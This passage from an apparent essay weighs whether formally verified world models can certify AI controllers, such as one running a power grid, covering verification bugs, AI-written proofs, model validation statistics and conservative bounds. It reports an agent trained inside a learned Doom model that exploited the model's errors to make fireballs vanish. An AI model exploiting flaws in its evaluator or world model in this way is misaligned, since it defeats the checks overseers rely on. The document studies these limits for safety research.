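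Researchers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on numbers in a 16-bit instruction field. These did no harm because the next program in the chain rejected the impossible instructions. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

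CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, was verified, and in about six CPU-years of testing Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in it. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle end. CompCert's main developer responded to the findings by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could find no wrong-code errors.

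More bugs later appeared in CompCert's unverified steps, which come after the steps the proof covers. Monniaux and Boulmé report that CompCert sometimes printed the arguments of a rare arithmetic instruction in the wrong order, and that its code for copying blocks of memory was wrong on four kinds of processor.

They also found a subtler type of error. CompCert's descriptions of three kinds of processor omitted some of the registers, or small storage slots, that certain operations overwrite. No program seems to have gone wrong as a result, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation that does use them, proved it correct, and released a compiler that generated wrong code. The grid company would run the same risk if it reused a world model with a new controller, since an omission that was harmless with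 the old controller may be dangerous with the new one.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

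Several of the eleven were plain mistakes about the world. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could bring back old data, and a lost one could keep a server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi assumed the operating system would always deliver a client's request in one piece, and crashed when it did not.

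The faults in the tools were more alarming. When the program that searched for proofs crashed, one of IronFleet's tools reported that the software had passed. In that case it would have approved any program, even one containing a false assertion. One of the two faulty specifications, for an application using Chapar, contained a check that was always true. The other did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. Its developers did not consider this a bug because they had never intended to guarantee it.

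The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols in more than eight months, although protocols are notoriously difficult to get right. In a year's sample of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Verification should still help, because a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the tools contain another mistake that hides it.

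The layers where the faults occurred were also small, usually a few hundred lines of code, and the researchers built a toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the 16 faults. Testing was still necessary, but proof had greatly reduced how much there was to test.

### What seL4 assumes

Tegmark and Omohundro cited the seL4 kernel for the effort it took to verify. According to the seL4 project, the kernel's proofs eliminate whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The project's list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, states that the proofs still rely on about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

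The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. This assumption is known to be false because the model omits timing. An attacker may be able to learn something from how long an operation takes, and the proof does not rule this out.

Attacks on hardware have broken assumptions that few people would have thought to write down. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) discusses Rowhammer, an attack that changes the contents of memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Formal models of computers normally assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. *BP* also discusses Spectre, which exploits the fact that modern processors execute some instructions before it is clear that they are needed. This can leave traces in the processor's cache that a straightforward reading of the program would rule out. Both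 attacks can defeat a system that has been proved secure without refuting any theorem.

Murray and van Oorschot still see considerable value in proofs, because an assessor can set aside thousands of lines of code and concentrate on the assumptions. But doing so takes expertise. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Murray and van Oorschot add that the formal model of ARM processors behind another security proof is about 7,000 lines long and differs from real processors where the manual leaves their behaviour undefined.

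### Recent cases

Similar faults still occur now that AI systems help to write and attack verified software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a common data compression program. Lean is a proof assistant like Coq. According to jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs on generated inputs revealed no memory errors in the application code, but they did reveal two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One allowed an attacker to make the program unavailable, because nobody had specified that this must not happen. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

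A dispute over libcrux, a verified cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, concerns the verified code itself. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in that code. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The third was in a correctness proof that, according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's documentation describes as complete. This is a critic's account, but if it is right, the library's users were relying on a wrong specification and an unfinished proof, and they could not have known this from the word "verified".

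All these cases support trusting verified code more than ordinary code. They do not give a failure rate, because nobody recorded how many hours of normal use passed before the faults caused problems. They may also make the approach look more reliable than it would be for a power grid. These proofs depend on network protocols and processors that people designed and documented, while a proof about a grid would depend on assumptions about the weather and the behaviour of millions of customers.

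### Proving is becoming the easier part

Until recently, little software was verified, mainly because of the cost of proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, describes the work as a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company.

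*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), published on the Russian technology site OpenNET, explains the method. The libraries already had automated tests that ran them on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Software turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs average about 600,000 lines for each compiled program.

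A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running a complete program. AI models helped produce the proof, guided by human experts. So by late 2026, AI could write proofs about real software on a scale no team of people could match.

Modelling and specification remained awkward in both projects. OpenNET reports that Claude's proofs are about code for RISC-V processors. Leip calls the far more common x86 processors notably harder to model, even though their makers publish detailed manuals. The specification for the 123 libraries was also unusually easy to get, because almost nobody wants a program to crash, whatever its purpose.

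Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with another kind of error, in which software violates the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has none, someone must first work out those rules.

AI might write the world models too. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each game, including its players, states, possible actions and the probabilities of what happens next. Each language model tried each game three times, producing 135 world models.

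An automatic audit checked that the world models ran and were consistent, for example that probabilities added up to one. Of the 135 models, 134 passed. When the researchers compared these 134 with reference models they had written themselves, ignoring differences in names and order, only 28 matched exactly.

| Language model | Share of the reference that it reproduced | Share of its own output that the reference supports | Exact matches out of 27 |
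|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 14% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 27% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 49% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 45% | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43% | 41% | 6 |

Requiring an exact match is a harsh standard, because a world model that splits one state into two scores lower even if it describes the same game. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that some of the games have several reasonable formalisations. They also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for this part of the study and compared only the first three moves. The results probably understate what current systems can do with more time.

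Some of the errors were real, though. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the instructions explicitly excluded, and its world model grew to 101 states. The audit did not flag this because the invented game was internally consistent.

For a safety proof, extra hazards in a world model are only an inconvenience, as with the pessimistic battery model, but missing hazards can make the guarantee worthless. On the games, all five language models mostly added things. On more open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five mostly left things out and reproduced only 21 to 38 percent of what the researchers expected. The more dangerous kind of error therefore appeared in the descriptions that most resemble real life, although the references for these were looser.

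Small changes in wording also affected the world model. In one scenario, Llama produced a world model with 8 states when the description named India and 16 when it named the United States. Each country had only one generated version, so chance may account for some of the difference. A checklist of things that each world model should mention barely detected such differences, although a proof might well depend on them.

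Modelling now looks scarcer than proof writing, mainly because a model is much harder to check than a proof. A program of a few hundred lines can reject a faulty proof, whoever or whatever wrote it, but no program can check M against the world in the same way. The closest substitute in this study was a reference written by hand.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will also help here, for instance by criticising proposed specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. The company could do the same with world models by asking several AI systems to model the grid separately and having engineers investigate every difference. That would probably expose many mistakes, but it would not expose omissions that all the systems shared. The experiments with multiple versions of a program suggest that there would be some shared omissions.

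## Whether validating the world model needs as many trials as testing the system

According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, a controller verified for n steps stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the highest chance of a model error in any step. The grid company can also start with the probability of safety it needs and use the formula to work out how small ε has to be.

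Suppose the controller makes one decision a minute and the company verifies it for 10,000 minutes at a time, just under a week. The company accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a regional collapse in each period, which is slightly stricter than its limit of 10^-8 per hour. For small ε, (1 − ε)^n is approximately 1 − nε, so 10^4 × ε can be at most 10^-6. This limits ε to 10^-10, which means the model can be wrong in no more than one minute in ten billion.

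The company might try to show this by comparing the model with the real grid minute by minute and finding no errors. By the 3/n rule, it would need 3 × 10^10 minutes without an error, or about 57,000 years. If it tested the controller directly, counting each 10,000-minute period as one trial, it would need 3 million periods without a collapse, which is also 3 × 10^10 minutes. The two figures always match. A total risk of r over n steps requires ε to be r/n, so validating the model takes 3/ε = 3n/r error-free steps. Testing the controller directly takes 3/r periods of n steps each, which is the same number of steps.

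This calculation assumes that the minutes the company observes are independent and resemble the minutes to come. It also assumes that someone notices every error. An error is easy to notice when the model rules out an event that then happens, but much harder when the model only gives the event too low a probability. If a line fails on a day when the model put the chance at one in a thousand, the model may still be right, and the company would have to count many failures to find out that the real chance was one in 500. Finally, the calculation treats every model error as if it caused a collapse.

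Even on these assumptions, the model has one advantage. The company can test it against records from when people ran the grid, without putting an AI system in charge. Thirty years of minute-by-minute records contain about 16 million steps. If the model fits all of them, and the company did not use them to build it, ε is below about 2 × 10^-7 with 95 percent confidence. This evidence is cheap to collect and puts nobody at risk, but the bound it gives is about 1,900 times too high.

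### The sceptical argument

The calculation suggests a general argument against replacing tests with proofs:

1. A guarantee about the real grid is no stronger than the claim that the model is right about everything the proof relies on.
2. That claim is empirical.
3. Showing empirically that an event is rare takes a number of trials in proportion to its rarity.
4. The company therefore needs about as many trials with a world model as without one.

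Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, tells proponents of verification in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that they have not solved the problem and have "just moved it around a bit", because they must now convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

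Hatfield-Dodds's example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesisers should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what all the DNA in the human body does. Almost all the work would go into building the model, and very little into the proof.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a similar point about every very low estimate of risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

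P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

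They say an argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model is inadequate, or its calculations contain a mistake. They think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of these mistakes, but it doesn't make the theory or the model any more adequate.

Their formula also shows that a model can be wrong from the start, which the per-step calculation obscures. A fixed ε treats the model like a component that occasionally fails, but if the model omits a hazard, every step of the proof relies on the same omission. If the hazard matters only in a rare kind of storm, the model will fit the records perfectly until one occurs.

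### Model errors that do no harm

The model need not be right about everything the proof relies on. Ord and colleagues ask only that a model be adequate, meaning it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the task requires. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is wrong but adequate for most engineering. Wang and colleagues propose counting an error as "decision-critical" only if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plans the system considers feasible or which plan it ranks as safest.

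If few model errors are harmful, the company can tolerate many more of them. The table shows how long it would have to observe the grid without seeing a model error:

| Share of model errors that cause a collapse | Permitted errors per minute | Error-free minutes needed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10^-10 | 3 × 10^10 | 57,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 | 570 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 | 5.7 years |

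The last row is feasible only if the company also knows that just one model error in 10,000 causes a collapse. To show this by observation, it would need to see about 30,000 model errors without a collapse. At one error per million minutes, that would take 57,000 years, the same as before. The company saves time only if it has another reason to think that most errors are harmless. For example, it might know that the model's demand forecasts are never off by more than 2 percent and that the grid keeps 5 percent in reserve.

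A robot experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used a very simple model for both a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one, in which each robot moves forward and turns. They sent the wheeled robot to random positions, gave it random commands and measured how far its movement differed from the model's prediction. They took the largest difference in 600 measurements as their error bound.

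The confidence that such a bound covers all but a fraction ε of further measurements is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where N is the number of measurements. The same formula applies to failure-free testing. With 600 measurements, it gives 95 percent confidence that the bound covers at least 99.5 percent of further measurements. The researchers then searched for controllers that worked in a simulation with errors up to the bound, and tried the ones they chose on the real robots. The wheeled robots completed all 40 of their runs and the four-legged robot all 10, without hitting anything.

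In the simulation, a run could last up to 200 steps. If the error can exceed the bound in 0.5 percent of steps, the formula guarantees only a 37 percent chance (0.995^200) that a 200-step run stays within it. If larger errors were that frequent and each caused a crash, 40 successes in a row would have been almost impossible. So most of the larger errors must have been harmless, or they were rarer than the measurements could show. The 40 successes alone only rule out crash rates above about 7 percent.

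Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the joint paper on guaranteed-safe AI, gives another example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But a robot can do that while missing quite a few balls, and Ammann notes that the approximation had no certified error bound.

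### Sharing the evidence between controllers

The company can also reuse its model, a point missing from the sceptical argument. Ten controllers would each need 3 million periods of direct testing, but the company could verify all ten against a single validated model. Akella and colleagues did this on a small scale, going through at least ten sets of controllers for each robot. Each verification step used 500 simulated scenarios that they would otherwise have had to run on hardware, so the 600 measurements replaced thousands of physical tests.

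Sharing the model among controllers reduces the validation work for each one, but it doesn't make the first guarantee easier to get. The company could get that guarantee sooner by pooling data with other grids. A hundred grids with equally long records would bring the company within a factor of about 19 of its target, if the same model described all of them equally well. But each grid has its own lines, weather and market, so the company would have to know which parts of the model hold everywhere. And if the shared model has a dangerous error, every controller that relies on it may fail for the same reason.

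Even a careful measurement of model error depends on assumptions about what kind of error to expect. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) re-examined a controller for a small wheeled robot in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. The controller's designers had measured the difference between their model and a detailed simulator, assuming that the simulator always responds to a command in the same way. But the simulator includes random noise, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point.

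Sangeerth and colleagues allow for this noise by repeating each measurement many times and averaging. The number of repetitions is inversely proportional to the accepted probability that the bound is wrong, so reducing that probability from 1 percent to one in a billion would take ten million times as many repetitions. Stronger assumptions about the noise would reduce the number considerably, but the engineers would have to justify those assumptions. The method also measures the difference from a simulator, which the researchers assume is close to reality.

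### Testing the parts separately

Testing the grid's components separately reduces the number of trials needed much more. Suppose a certain kind of collapse happens only if a protective relay and its backup both fail to disconnect a damaged line. Engineers can put each relay on a bench and operate it once a second. After 30,000 operations without a failure, which take a little over eight hours, they can be 95 percent confident that the relay fails at most once in 10,000 operations. If the two relays fail independently, both fail together at most once in a hundred million operations. Showing this by testing the pair together would take 300 million operations, or nine and a half years.

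Engineers can therefore sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event without running trials in proportion to its rarity, because the event can be a combination of more common events that they can study one at a time. But the calculation then depends on the rule for combining them. The two relays may not fail independently if they run the same faulty software or sit in the same flooded building, and testing each relay separately on a bench cannot detect this dependence. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed how badly the assumption of independence can fail for programs.

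### Butler and Finelli's dilemma

Butler and Finelli generalised this difficulty. After rejecting the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, they asked whether a more sophisticated model of joint failures could replace it. In their view, any such model either contains quantities that nobody can measure in a feasible time, or contains only measurable quantities and a formula for calculating the tiny probability of interest from them.

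A model can't show ultra-reliability if its quantities can't be measured. If they can be measured, the whole result depends on the formula. The independence assumption is one such formula. It sets the extra probability of joint failure to zero, whatever the failure rates of the individual versions. Butler and Finelli saw little hope of deriving the right formula from fundamental laws, "since the error process occurs in the human mind". That leaves experiments, which can check the formula only where failures are frequent enough to observe, so they can show that it is wrong but not that it holds for ultra-reliable systems.

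They concluded that justifying such a formula takes far more testing than justifying a single system, because the formula has to hold for a whole class of programs. Testers would have to run each program in a large sample from that class for more than 100,000 years.

A world model of the grid could have the same problem. Engineers might find that small power cuts follow a formula relating their size to their frequency, and extend it to regional collapses that nobody has seen. The formula could be very accurate for cuts that happen every month but wrong by a factor of a hundred for one that happens every ten thousand years, and engineers couldn't feasibly observe the grid for long enough to discover the error.

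However, Butler and Finelli based their pessimism on how people make mistakes, and much of a grid consists of wires, transformers and spinning generators. They thought it reasonable to assume that physical failures in electrically isolated processors are independent, though they added that nobody can prove or test this. They objected to engineers making the same assumption about design errors.

For physical processes, the formula can come from a law that scientists have tested in many other settings. In an example from Ord and colleagues, astronomers estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth by combining a theory of gravity with measurements of the asteroid's position, speed and mass. They do not need to observe any collisions. The estimate can be very low because the evidence for the theory comes from common events that follow the same law, such as the motions of planets and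 other asteroids.

The dilemma is therefore much weaker for the parts of the model that rest on well-tested physics, but it still applies to the parts that depend on human decisions, such as those of grid operators, electricity traders, saboteurs and the programmers who wrote the relay software. It also applies to a neural network that has learned to predict the grid from data, even if everything it predicts is physical. Nobody derived the network's formulas from physical laws, and its developers could check them only against events common enough to appear in the data.

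If one hazard depends on both a transformer and a trader, the trader limits what the company can claim. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The company would then not have to estimate how often traders do something dangerous, but it would still need to know that the set is large enough.

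### When the controller seeks out the errors

All these ways of saving trials work only if the model is about as accurate under the new controller as it was when the company measured its errors. This is doubtful if the company chose the controller by searching for one that does well in the model. Suppose the search compares a million controllers, and the model is accurate for all but one, which it overrates so much that it gets the best rating. The search will always choose that controller, while a random pick would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

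*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how, in 2018, the AI researchers David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom inside a model that had learned the game from observation. The agent was supposed to survive while monsters threw fireballs at it. It found a way to make the fireballs go out before they reached it, which is possible in the model but not in the real game. The agent had no information about which parts of the model were wrong, and just kept whatever behaviour scored well.

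The same thing could happen in an ordinary warehouse. In an example from Florent Delgrange's *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a delivery robot that has learned mostly from the main corridor discovers a very attractive shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has hardly ever been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange points out that current estimates of model error often assume a fixed distribution of data, which no longer holds once the robot changes its route.

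Akella and colleagues made the same assumption about their robots. Their 99.5 percent figure applies to random positions and commands, but a controller that steers around obstacles does not visit positions or give commands at random. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about a model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which may be right on average and still be wrong for the plans the system chooses.

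A mathematical result suggests that this weakness is hard to remove. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, defines a model as exploitable if it favours one policy (a rule for choosing actions) over another that does better in reality. The paper proves that when the available policies include a continuous range, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or all the policies do equally well. Restricting the choice to policies that are close to the best does not prevent this.

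The theorem shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not that a search will find the pair or that the difference matters. It also concerns which policy is better, and a safety proof only has to show that a policy stays within a limit. A deliberately pessimistic model may rank two safe controllers in the wrong order without approving a dangerous one.

The researchers also work out how long a plan can be before the model's errors become serious. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and δ is the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the real ones for any situation and action. If the planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps, one policy cannot be better than another by more than ε in the model and worse by more than ε in reality. (This ε is a difference in total reward, unlike the ε in the earlier formula.) The smallest ε this guarantees is about 100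 times δ for a horizon of 10 steps and about 10,000 times δ for 100 steps.

This result holds however hard the system searches for errors, because δ is the worst case over all situations and actions. This also makes the result difficult to use, because the company can learn from its records how often the model was wrong in situations that arose, but very little about the worst situation that a new controller might create.

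Recent work on robots shows that learned models tend to be too optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) used world models to predict videos of two-armed robots carrying out simulated tasks, and compared the predicted success rates with the true ones. The baseline models' predictions were clearly too high, especially for the least successful robots, because the models often showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. A best-fit line through the results implies that these models would predict a success rate of about 9 percent for a robot that never succeeds.

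Such errors are worrying because a safety assessor most needs to recognise the systems that fail. The DreamTrue researchers used additional training to remove nearly all of the bias and reduce the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That is a substantial improvement, but the remaining error is still far larger than the grid company's limit.

Training in an imperfect model can still be worthwhile. *WoVR* (2026) warns that training robots on events invented by a model gives them an incentive to exploit its systematic errors, and proposes ways to limit this exploitation. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports that robots trained in a world model with such precautions succeeded at 63.7 percent of simulated tasks, compared with 48.7 percent before the training and 56.8 percent with an earlier method of training in a world model. The robots therefore learned a good deal that was true, and the precautions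 seem to have helped.

Researchers don't always find exploitation when they look for it. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the rewards that a planner predicted in a simple balancing task were close to those it received. The researchers think this is probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners in a simulated navigation task. All of them predicted more reward than they received, and the gap grew from about 2.1 when planning 10 steps ahead to about 2.5 at 30 steps. A planner that used the model's gradients to improve its plans overestimated its reward the most at 20 and 30 steps, though the differences between planners were small. The researchers found no evidence that combining this planner with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling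 alone did.

These experiments suggest that serious exploitation is not inevitable and that short plans help. But they measured average rewards over a limited number of runs, so they would not have revealed an error that a planner exploits once in a million runs.

The grid company therefore cannot assume that an error rate measured during the years of human operation will hold under an AI controller. It could measure the rate again with the new controller in charge, but that would mean running the controller on the real grid and waiting for something to go wrong, which is the direct test the model was supposed to replace.

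### Does every safety method have the same problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They first reply that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee. This would keep the company from overstating its guarantee, but it would not supply the missing evidence. If nobody can justify an ε below 10^-7, the strongest guarantee the company can honestly give for 10,000 minutes is a collapse risk of at most one in a thousand.

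Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans reliably. If a machine can do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks such models cannot exist. But a system whose plans work nine times out of ten can be dangerous, while the company needs a model that is almost never dangerously wrong. People may also be unable to understand the system's own model, and they would have little reason to trust it if they suspected the system itself.

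Finally, they say the objection applies to every method, since they all rely on beliefs about the world that could be false. If nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way. Ammann adds that, unless researchers find a general way to give AI systems the right goals, it is not clear that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones.

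This is a good reply to anyone who uses the sceptical argument to defend testing. A tester who has seen 3 million good weeks still assumes that next week will resemble them. Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling has no advantage here, since the people who list the threats can forget one as easily as the people who write the world model. A formal model may even do better, because the verifier can find combinations of known hazards that nobody on the team had thought of. Hatfield-Dodds considers formal verification an important part of a portfolio but objects to exaggerated claims for it.

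But the reply only shows that the two methods are equally uncertain. If testing cannot justify a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour and modelling relies on assumptions that are just as uncertain, then neither method justifies that rate, and the company should perhaps not hand over the grid. How much each method assumes also matters. The company could limit the AI controller to 1 percent of the supply and leave the rest to the existing system. It would still need a model, but mainly of how the grid copes with losing that 1 percent, and grid operators have plenty of experience with small losses.

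The number of trials therefore depends on what the company claims about the model. If it claims that the model predicts the grid correctly in all but one minute in ten billion, and its only evidence is that the predictions have been right so far, it needs as many trials as it would to test the controller. It needs far fewer if well-tested laws support the claim, or if the claim is more modest. A proof of safety needs only the more modest claim that the grid never does anything worse than the model allows, even if the model doesn't predict exactly what the grid will do.

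## Replacing exact predictions with conservative bounds

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI rely heavily on models that set limits instead of making exact predictions. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 on a temperature. If the temperature is 31 one day and 49 the next, the model is right on both days without predicting either value. If the equipment fails only above 60, this limit is enough for a safety proof, and nobody has to measure the starting temperature exactly or simulate how the heat spreads.

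In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it also captures everything that is true. A safety proof needs soundness but can do without completeness. Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition for a sound abstraction as

f # a ⪯ a # g.

Here f is one step of the real system, g is one step of the model, and a translates a real state into the model's coarser terms. The symbol # means "followed by", and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side allows. Suppose the model records a robot's speed only in bands one metre per second wide, and the robot brakes briefly from 2.37 m/s to 1.96 m/s. To be sound, the model must allow a step from the 2–3 m/s band to the 1–2 m/s band, and the same holds for every other change of speed the real robot can make.

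A model that is sound for one step is sound for any number of steps, because f # f # a ⪯ f # a # g ⪯ a # g # g, and so on. The company therefore avoids the factor (1 − ε)^n, which becomes small over a long period even if errors are rare, but the model's slack adds up with each step. The pessimistic battery model allows a loss of up to 0.1 percentage points of charge per idle minute, so after ten idle hours it allows a loss of up to 60 points, even if the real battery has lost less than one.

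### Leaving the probabilities open

Ammann's model assigns no probabilities, not even equal ones, to temperatures below 50. This is called nondeterminism, and it means the verifier must check the controller at every temperature in the range, as if an adversary were choosing the temperature.

A model can also leave probabilities partly unspecified by allowing a set of probability distributions instead of just one. This is called imprecise probability, and the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues permits it.

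In the earlier example of two transmission lines, each line fails on at most one day in a thousand, but the failures aren't independent because ice storms can affect both lines. If the company's model allows the failures to be related in any way, the chance that both lines fail on a given day can be anything from zero to one in a thousand. The model is now consistent with ice storms, but its limit on double failures is a thousand times weaker than it was under independence. The company must therefore either show that the grid survives losing both lines or find evidence about how closely the failures are related.

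### A robot that has to stop

Suppose a warehouse robot can see obstacles 5 metres ahead and takes half a second to react before it brakes. At speed v it needs

v/2 + v²/(2μg)

metres to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the greatest braking force to the robot's weight. The robot stops sooner on a floor with more friction. If engineers prove that it stops in time at some lowest value of μ, they have proved it for every higher value as well, without having to know how common each value is.

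| Lowest friction assumed | Roughly the worst surface this covers | Highest speed with a proof | Time to travel 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Dry concrete | 5.3 m/s | 19 s |
| 0.4 | Wet concrete | 4.6 m/s | 22 s |
| 0.2 | Packed snow | 3.6 m/s | 28 s |
| 0.1 | Ice | 2.7 m/s | 37 s |
| 0.05 | Wet ice | 2.0 m/s | 50 s |

We need hardly any evidence to believe that no part of a warehouse floor is ever more slippery than wet ice, and much more to believe that none is more slippery than dry concrete. But a robot that is safe on wet ice takes more than twice as long to do its work. Ramps add a further problem, because gravity on a 6 percent slope cancels about 0.06 of the friction coefficient. If the lower bound on friction is 0.05, the robot could slide downhill however slowly it was moving, so we can't prove that it is safe. A lower bound of zero would be correct in every warehouse,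 but it would not let the robot move at all.

Conservative bounds can restrict cars much more. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for provably safe driving that Intel and Mobileye were using in their test cars. They calculated how far one car must stay behind another when both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake. If the rear car can always brake at 1 g, it needs a gap of 48.6 metres. If it might manage only 0.05 g, as on ice, it needs 727 metres. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other road users would tolerate such gaps on a warm summer day.

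Assuming that the car in front never brakes harder than 1 g shortens the required following distance by about 32 metres in either case. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than that, but owners can fit better brakes and tyres, and a boulder falling onto the road could stop a car faster than any brakes.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original rules. The formula for a safe distance compared only the positions where the two cars would stop. If the rear car had much better brakes, its calculated path could pass through the front car and still end behind it, even though real cars would crash. Pessimistic assumptions about brakes and friction don't help if the formula doesn't account for a way of crashing. It may also be unclear which assumption is pessimistic. The friction floor works for the warehouse robot because less friction always means a longer stop, but a complicated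 system may be most dangerous at a value in the middle of the allowed range.

### What measurements show about a bound

The claim that friction never falls below 0.2 is still a claim about the world. Suppose the company measures friction at 3,000 randomly chosen places and times in its warehouses, and every reading is above 0.2. By the 3/n rule, it can be 95 percent confident that friction is below 0.2 in at most one in a thousand of all such places and times. To lower that limit to one in a hundred million, it would need 300 million readings, all above 0.2.

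Switching from exact predictions to bounds does not reduce the number of trials needed, but it can make each trial much easier to run. A thousand robots that each record the friction at a thousand stops a day would collect 300 million readings in 300 days, without hitting anyone. Testing for collisions would require 300 million encounters with obstacles. But readings from the same floor in the same week are not fully independent, and perhaps none would be taken on a floor wet from a burst pipe.

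Akella and colleagues took 2,400 measurements of a wheeled robot. They used the first 600 to calculate a bound covering 99.5 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence, and the other 1,800 to check it. The bound covered more than 99.5 percent of the full set. For the four-legged robot they took only 100 measurements, which supports a bound covering 97 percent of cases with the same confidence.

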